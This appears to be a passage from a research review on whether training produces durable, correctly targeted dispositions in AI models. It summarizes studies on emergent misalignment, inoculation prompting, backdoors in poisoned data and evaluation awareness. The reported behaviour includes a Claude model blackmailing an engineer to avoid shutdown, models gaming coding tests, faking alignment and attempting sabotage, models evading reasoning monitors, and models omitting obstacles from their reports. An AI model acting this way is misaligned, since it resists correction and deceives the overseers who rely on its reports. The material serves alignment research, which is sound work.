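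$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the model's error on the second language, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of first-language training. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information for the first language, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls weights that were important for the first language back toward their old values and leaves those that mattered little nearly free to change. If one weight has a hundred times the Fisher information of another, moving it the same distance from its old value adds a hundred times as much to the penalty.

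A strong penalty preserved the first language but almost completely blocked the second, while a weak one did the reverse. At the strength the researchers chose, the models kept part of the first language and learned the second only up to a limit that longer training didn't raise. A developer who used this penalty to protect a good disposition would face the same trade-off, and the penalty would protect any early mistakes equally well.

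Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that earlier, much smaller networks became hard to change with later training because they had little spare capacity. If that is right, today's larger models should be even less likely to have a sensitive period that closes on its own.

### Text about how AIs behave

The text used to pretrain language models includes a lot about AI, including stories about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's behavior. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text during *midtraining*, a stage before fine-tuning. For some models, about 1% of the text was artificial articles, stories and reports in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well, while for others the AI in these documents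 acts badly.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The baseline model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, lowering the 45% rate only to 31%.

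All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, first on about two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned option.

| Documents about AI added | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Good behavior, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behavior, only in midtraining | 6% | 24% |
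| Good behavior, only after midtraining | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behavior, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behavior, only in midtraining | 67% | 45% |
| Bad behavior, only after midtraining | 74% | 46% |

The late documents had the largest immediate effect, although there were only about a tenth as many of them. The effect of good documents best survived fine-tuning when the researchers had spread them throughout training. This might suggest a sensitive period, but those models had also trained on far more of them, so quantity could explain the result. When the researchers spread bad documents throughout training, however, the fine-tuned model behaved better than one trained on no extra documents. A sensitive period doesn't easily explain both results, and each condition had only one training run.

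Tice and colleagues also continued training the finished models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the models' misalignment rates barely changed. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which is called *emergent misalignment*. The good documents did not consistently protect against it.

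### Rewriting or removing harmful text

Developers can also change how training data presents harm. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful text instead of deleting it, for instance as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is troubling. It also turns the worst passages into requests followed by refusals, and inserts a warning marker at scattered points in harmful text so that the model learns to associate the two.

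In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used these methods to study timing. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, giving some models the safety material from the start and others only harmless text for the first 20%, 60% or 100% of training. In ordinary text generation, the models that got the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and those that got only harmless text were the least safe.

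The earliest start worked best with a different method of generating text, which discards drafts when the model predicts that the warning marker will come next. The best time to start therefore depends partly on how the developer will use what the model has learned. Models that started earlier also trained on more safety material, so the experiment didn't isolate timing. But the amount of material can't fully explain the results, because the models that trained on the most were not the safest in ordinary use.

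*Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes the opposite approach, filtering dangerous technical subjects out of the pretraining data, and reports that this makes a model's safeguards resistant to tampering. This resistance is different from a lasting disposition. Fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal from a model that has learned a dangerous subject, but it has to teach the subject to a model that hasn't. Missing knowledge can be a durable safeguard, but it doesn't teach the model why it should refuse. Sam and colleagues' least safe models were the ones trained only on harmless text.

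### Documents about a model's intended character

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested whether training commercial models on documents before fine-tuning has lasting effects. In a test with a fictional scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to a gap in safety training, which had covered conversations but not tasks in which the model acts on its own. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

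Researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, a description of its intended character, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the models' blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly weak test of whether they persist because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior.

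OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found a weaker effect. The researchers trained a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. They then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, but gave it no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, models trained on documents about good AIs still did better than those trained on documents about bad ones, but the gap was smaller. In more realistic conversations, there was no consistent difference between the two. In tasks where the model acted on its own, both scored about the same as a model trained on neither set of documents.

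The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so their results don't directly conflict. Anthropic's documents may also have helped mainly by making later safety training more effective. OpenAI left out safety training to test the documents alone, and they had little effect beyond the original questions.

Training doesn't have to come early to have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behavior well outside the areas they trained on, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

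### Drifting back toward pretraining

Ji and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They took snapshots of a model from an earlier and a later stage of alignment training, then trained the earlier snapshot on the later stage's data and the later snapshot on the earlier stage's data. In every model and dataset they tried, training error was lower when they moved the later snapshot back, which they call *resistance*. This measure is indirect, since the earlier data may be easier to predict.

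They also describe a *rebound*, in which a model trained to be safe quickly returns to its pretrained behavior when someone fine-tunes it on unsafe examples. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they attribute this to the pretraining data, which vastly outweighs the alignment data and so has a stronger influence. Models trained on more aligned examples started out better but got worse faster, and larger models declined more steeply at first.

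A better-aligned model can decline faster without a stronger pull, because it has further to fall. Suppose two models give safe answers 90% and 60% of the time, and unsafe training moves both halfway toward 40%. The first loses 25 percentage points and the second only 10, although the training affected them in the same way. If the first model ended up less safe than the second, that would be stronger evidence of a rebound.

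Tice and colleagues found no drift back during their extra training on code and multiple-choice questions. That training included no unsafe examples, so the result doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues' finding about unsafe fine-tuning.

### A few conflicting examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested whether early dispositions last only because nothing later challenges them. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair set of rules called the Charter, and others on text about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crews.

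The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the first group followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time. The early documents had determined how the models generalized from the ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced just 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first group, and choosing the cheapest crews fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The paper puts the conflicting examples at 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. Even with the larger figure, a model that gave every token equal weight would have followed the Charter more than 99.9% of the time, because

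$$\frac{80{,}000}{190{,}000{,}000 + 80{,}000} \approx 0.04\%$$

The early and later tokens weren't equivalent, since most of the early ones described the Charter and the later ones demonstrated the task. But an early disposition that 164 demonstrations can override isn't very secure, however much text went into it. The pattern held across several model sizes and with up to a billion tokens of early documents, although most conditions had only one training run.

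Models could also lose a disposition when no later example contradicted it. In another model, reading about the Charter raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task. In a separate experiment, models read about eight rules of a made-up programming language and were then fine-tuned on examples of four. They became less likely to follow the other four. Training that looks neutral to a developer can evidently affect a disposition.

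After the later training on 164 examples, the models still described and endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted it and then chose the cheapest crew. A developer who only asked these models about their values would have missed the change in their choices.

The old disposition may also have survived in a hidden form, as a chick's first attachment sometimes does after the chick switches to a new object. To check, researchers could give the same few examples favoring the Charter to the overridden model and to a model that had never read about it. If the overridden model came to favor the Charter much faster, the later training may have only masked its disposition, or the model may have relearned faster just because it still knew the rules. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need a third model that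 knew the rules but had never acted on them.

### Why some dispositions last

A disposition might last because the network has become less plastic, because so much early data supports it, or because later training never involves it. The best way to separate these explanations is to change one factor at a time.

| Possible reason for persistence | Experiment that changes mainly this | Result |
|---|---|---|
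| Lower plasticity | Constantinescu and colleagues' penalty on changing important weights | The models kept more of their first language but learned less of the second |
| Quantity of early data | Baines and colleagues' range of early training, from one million to a billion tokens | Quantity mattered less than what the fine-tuning examples favored |
| No contact with later training | Baines and colleagues' 164 conflicting examples | Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% |

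Lack of contact is the best-supported explanation of why dispositions last in ordinary language models. It also fits Tice and colleagues' finding that their models' behavior survived further training on code but not on harmful advice. The explanation is incomplete, however, because reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks weakened the effect of the Charter documents without contradicting them.

Plasticity may still contribute, because developers usually lower it by reducing the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. For Tice and colleagues' models, the learning rate peaked at 0.0003 in pretraining, 0.00008 in the first stage of fine-tuning and 0.000001 in the second. Early dispositions may therefore survive partly because later training takes much smaller steps, even if the network itself is no harder to change.

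To test whether early training makes a disposition more lasting, researchers would need to train two groups of models on the same set of documents, one group early in pretraining and the other late. They could then train whichever group had the weaker disposition on more documents until both behaved alike, and record how many each group needed. Both groups would then train on the same conflicting examples at the same learning rate. If the early group needed more of these examples to change its behavior, despite training on no more documents than the late group, the early timing would be the most likely reason. Testing the models only before the conflicting examples would miss this difference, as the ordinary preference test did with imprinted chicks.

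## Can training make a model learn the intended cue?

A lasting disposition is only useful if it is the intended one, and good results in training don't show which disposition a model has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

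During training, the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The reward was correct in every training level, but running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. A mole-rat in an ordinary burrow is in a similar position, because avoiding littermates also means avoiding kin unless someone moves pups between litters.

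A test score can hide the failure, since an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The exact cue the agent had learned is also hard to identify. Langosco and colleagues' agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and training used the estimates to improve the choice of actions. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the part that estimated reward had learned "reach the wall", while the part that chose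 actions had learned "go right". A developer who inspected only the reward estimates would have got the agent's goal wrong.

Sometimes the training data doesn't show which cue the designer intended. The researchers trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training levels fit both goals.

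### How many exceptions does training need?

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the cue doesn't lead to the goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, and that randomizing the coin in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins everywhere.

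Neither figure reliably applies to other tasks. When Langosco and colleagues put cheese in the corner of a maze and gradually widened the area where it could appear, agents kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar mazes and varied the share of exceptions from one level in 100,000 to one in ten.

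| Task | Proxy the agent could learn | Share of exceptions at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Go to the right-hand end | 2% |
| Cheese beside a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in a corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys that open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Langosco and colleagues didn't test shares between zero and 2%, so CoinRun may need fewer exceptions than the table suggests.

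In Baines and colleagues' trading experiment, conflicting examples, also at a 2% share, were enough to override what a model had learned earlier. A few examples that separate two motives can apparently determine which one a model learns. Such examples are therefore as useful to someone who wants to corrupt a model as to a developer who can find them.

### Choosing levels by regret

In a complicated environment, a developer may not know which situations separate the goal from its proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for these situations automatically by measuring *regret*, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent achieves. For an agent with policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, regret is

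$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the average score.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000, and an agent that ignores the cheese scores 0 there instead of 1. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, and this agent's average is 0.001 below the best possible. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best score, it may produce an agent that ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that such an agent can count as nearly optimal whenever the share of exceptional levels is no larger than the gap that training leaves between the agent's score and the best possible score.

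In their alternative, an *adversary* chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the aim of training is to make that worst-case regret as small as possible. An agent that always goes to the corner now faces mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so its regret is 1 instead of 0.001. Because the agent can see which level it is in, a perfect agent would have no regret on any level. An agent whose worst case is within 0.001 of perfect therefore loses at most 0.001 on any level, and the same limit holds for any mixture of levels it meets later.

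Regret works better than a low score as the adversary's target, because an adversary seeking low scores could pick mazes with no route to the cheese. The agent has nothing to learn in those mazes, and its regret there is zero because no agent could do better.

The guarantee assumes an ideal adversary, and real ones are limited. One version in the experiments saved the high-regret levels it found and replayed them. Another also made random edits to those levels. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of the levels were exceptions, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version combined edits with a program that calculated each level's best possible score, and it worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception.

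The best possible score usually can't be calculated, so the practical versions used the best score the agent had ever achieved in that level. An adversary of this kind can't expose a mistake unless the agent has already done better in the same level by chance. In the maze with keys and chests, this seldom happened in exceptional levels, so the estimates of the agent's regret were too low, and the version with edits did worse than ordinary training.

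The method also needs a way to find or create exceptional levels, and a reward that is correct in them. Natural selection has no adversary that finds or creates such cases, because it acts on average reproduction, much as ordinary training acts on average score. Leedale and colleagues did something closer to this when they swapped mole-rat pups, although they were trying to identify the cue rather than change it.

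### When narrow examples teach a broad trait

Language models can learn an unintended lesson much broader than a direction of travel. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to the online post *model organisms for emergent misalignment*, the models encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans. Experts whom the researchers surveyed before publishing had not expected this.

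In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, who worked on the study, describes two control experiments that help identify what the models had learned from. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. Training on insecure code that the user had asked for produced basically none either. The request gave the assistant an innocent reason to write the code. The models seem to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant writing them, and not just from the code.

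Unlike jailbroken models, the trained models also mostly refused harmful requests, so the training had done something other than remove their safety training.

A model can become misaligned without training on harmful examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned on other questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treated the odd answers as signs of ill will. Alternatively, any persistent departure from how an assistant normally talks may weaken the rest of its usual character.

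The size of the effect varies widely. A reader commenting on *model organisms for emergent misalignment* points out that the rate was only 4% to 6% in Qwen-2.5, an open model, and accuses the original study of choosing test questions that favored its headline results. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of a larger model's answers from zero to 40.7%. The models, data and questions all differed, so these rates can't be compared directly, but the larger one is unlikely to be noise.

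What a model learns from narrow data also depends on what the model was like before that training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they read test questions, before any narrow training. They could use this activity to predict how aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fit the training data equally well without the broad misalignment, but didn't find one.

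This bias is a little like a rat's readiness to blame flavor for illness, except that it wasn't selected for accuracy. Pretraining on human text presumably taught the models that people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. That is a reasonable inference about people, but in these models it makes a narrow fault spread to other behavior.

Anthropic found a similar spread in training that was closer to its normal practice (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). Researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage. Further safety training in ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversational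 tests, but it stayed misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own. The safety training had apparently tied its good behavior to another incidental cue, whether the situation looked like a chat.

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. One model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers after training on 200 benign samples. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Evans, mentions that narrow training on good behavior might also produce broadly good behavior. If so, narrow training generally has broad effects on these models, and the training examples determine whether those effects are good or bad.

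### Asking for the unwanted behavior

If innocent requests keep the model from learning the broad lesson, developers can add such requests on purpose. In *inoculation prompting*, they begin each training example with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tested this by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When they added an instruction to use capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

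The same technique worked on emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced its misaligned answers afterwards, whether it had trained on insecure code, cheating or odd tastes. The model still learned the narrow behavior in each case.

A model that already shows a trait because of the instruction has less to learn from examples of it. Another paper from October 2025, by Wichers and colleagues and also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), contains a simple theory that makes this more exact. Let $T^*$ be how strongly the training favors a trait, and $s$ how strongly the model shows it under the instruction before training. The change in its ordinary behavior is then roughly

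$$\Delta \approx k\,(T^* - s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is gone.

Suppose the training favors a brevity of 8 on a ten-point scale, and $k$ is 0.5. If the instruction brings out a brevity of only 2, the model's ordinary answers become briefer by 3 points. If it brings out 8, they don't change, and if it brings out 10, they become less brief by 1 point. Wichers and colleagues tested the theory with training that favored playful, brief answers. When the instruction during training asked for brevity, the model learned almost none of it, but became nearly as playful as it would have without the instruction. In some tests, the prompt brought out more of a trait than the training favored, and training pushed the trait in the opposite direction.

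The instruction has to describe the trait. Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts didn't help, nor did a prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code. They also taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked much worse than asking for capitals.

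When an instruction already explains the unwanted behavior, training changes the model's general character less. In a roughly similar way, a strong cue keeps an animal from learning much about a weak one.

A serious weakness of inoculation is that the model still has the trait. It gave some misaligned answers without any instruction, though very rarely. A simple system prompt about the code it writes could bring the misalignment back, even though the prompt didn't ask for anything harmful and hadn't appeared in training. The model may have learned to show the trait only in certain contexts, and a developer doesn't fully control which ones.

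The wording of the prompt also matters in ways that are hard to predict. For example, prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil. Developers also can't name a trait they don't know about, so they can't use this method on the unexpected traits that matter most.

Tan and colleagues tested only training on written examples, but Anthropic's cheating experiment extends the result to reinforcement learning. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still learned to cheat but no longer became broadly misaligned.

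### Removing a concept while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, work on the inside of the model instead of its instructions. A network represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. The researchers find directions for concepts they don't want the model to use, and remove them throughout fine-tuning. If $h$ is the network's activity and $v$ is a direction of length 1, they replace $h$ with

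$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In an example with only two numbers, if $h = (3, 4)$ and the first number represents the unwanted concept, the network continues with $(0, 4)$. It can't reduce its errors by relying on that concept, so it has to learn the task another way. After training, the researchers stop removing the concept.

This method was tested on three tasks, including emergent misalignment. It cut misaligned answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the training task or changing the training data. A related method steers the model toward or away from a character, or *persona*, during fine-tuning. Soligo (2025) notes that this steering also affects whether the model learns the persona.

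Concept ablation resembles prepared learning in that both limit what a learner can connect with an outcome. But the rats' bias was more selective, since the cue they blamed depended on the punishment. Ablation removes a concept throughout fine-tuning, whatever the outcome, so it is more like training a rat that can't taste. A closer match would stop the model from linking coding examples with malice but still let it learn about malice from other examples.

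Selection favored the rats' bias over many generations in which flavor predicted illness, whereas a developer has to guess in advance which concept will mislead the model, and then find it. If two wrong cues fit the data and the developer removes only one, the model may learn the other.

One direction may also fail to capture everything that has gone wrong. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steered the model trained on risky financial advice toward honesty. Its two methods raised the model's score on an honesty test from 46% to between 75% and 79%, well above the 56% it had before it became misaligned. But 21% to 24% of the model's answers were still misaligned, about half as many as before steering. The steering was applied after the model had become misaligned, so the results are only indirect evidence about removing concepts during training.

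### Clean data can carry the wrong lesson

Developers can also screen out training examples that look harmful, but harmful data can still get through. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practice against the screen and succeeded with enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. "Looks harmful" is a proxy cue, and it fails against a writer who optimizes against it, much as egg inspection fails against a good enough cuckoo egg. A screen that judges each example separately may also miss what a model learns from many of them together.

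*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting examples to poisoned data could give small models a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The poisoned data had little effect on its own.

Clean examples without the trigger probably help for the same reason that moving the coin helped in CoinRun, where it let the agent learn which feature predicted reward. If every training example contains both the trigger and bad behavior, the model has no evidence that the trigger matters. Adding clean examples shows that the bad behavior occurs only with the trigger, so the model can learn that the trigger predicts when bad behavior is allowed.

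Tan and colleagues used this structure to build a backdoor deliberately, with 6,000 pieces of insecure code that included a trigger and 6,000 pieces of secure code that didn't. They largely prevented the backdoor by telling the model it was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token. The instruction didn't have to identify the token, but a prompt that mentioned evil without a trigger worked much less well. A developer would therefore need to suspect a backdoor but wouldn't need to know what triggers it.

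### A capable model can produce the cue itself

A model rewarded for passing tests can often pass them without doing the work, whereas a chick can't turn a box into its mother and a rat can't make poison safe by changing how it tastes. A more capable model may have more ways to pass without doing the work, so a cue that was valid for a weak model can fail for a strong one.

None of the methods above fully solves the problem of tests that reward cheating. A model can pass every test by writing the expected answers into useless code. It then gets the best possible test score, 1, so its measured regret is zero. But it scores 0 on what the developer wanted, so its regret by that standard is 1. An adversary that sees only the test results has no reason to choose this task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is right even in rare levels. Inoculation limits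 how far cheating spreads to other behavior, but Anthropic's model went on cheating.

Models now sometimes consider, in their written reasoning, how someone will grade or reward them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, called *verbalized metagaming*. It can be harmless, just as a student can wonder what an examiner wants and still answer honestly. It becomes a problem when the answer that would get the best grade isn't the most useful one.

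The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is already happening with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. He says the model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant (Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This is one user's judgment, not a measurement. OpenAI did find that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This could be because graders rewarded reports that sounded successful, but that explanation is a guess, and other kinds of training could have the same result.

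### A model may know when it is being tested

The mole-rats in Leedale and colleagues' mate-choice experiment presumably didn't know they were being studied, but researchers can no longer assume this about AI models. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported, from the model's system card, that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was in a test.

The tendency has grown since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it. If so, researchers will underestimate how often a model suspects it is being tested by counting only the times it says so.

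A model that can tell when it is being tested has one more cue to learn from. If developers correct bad behavior only where they can see it, "behave well" and "behave well when someone may be checking" earn the same reward, just as the coin and the end of the level did. Signs of a test could then act like a backdoor trigger, except that they would switch on good behavior instead of bad. Developers can easily move the coin away from the end of the level, but it is much harder to create training examples in which a model wrongly believes nobody is checking.

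A calculation with invented numbers shows how badly this could mislead a developer. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, and it misbehaves in 1% of all tests. Its rate of misbehavior when it doesn't suspect a test is then

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.90} = 0.10$$

If it never suspects a test in real use, it would misbehave there ten times as often as the tests suggest.

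A model that recognizes every test could still act the same way in all situations, so awareness of tests doesn't prove that it behaves worse elsewhere. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which could mean they are equally well aligned. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes equal scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. The scores alone can't show which reading is right. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

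A better experiment would give a model the same task with and without the features that mark it as a test, such as an implausibly neat scenario or an invented company name. A change in behavior would show that the model had learned to respond partly to those features. If its behavior stayed the same, the model might still have recognized both versions as tests.
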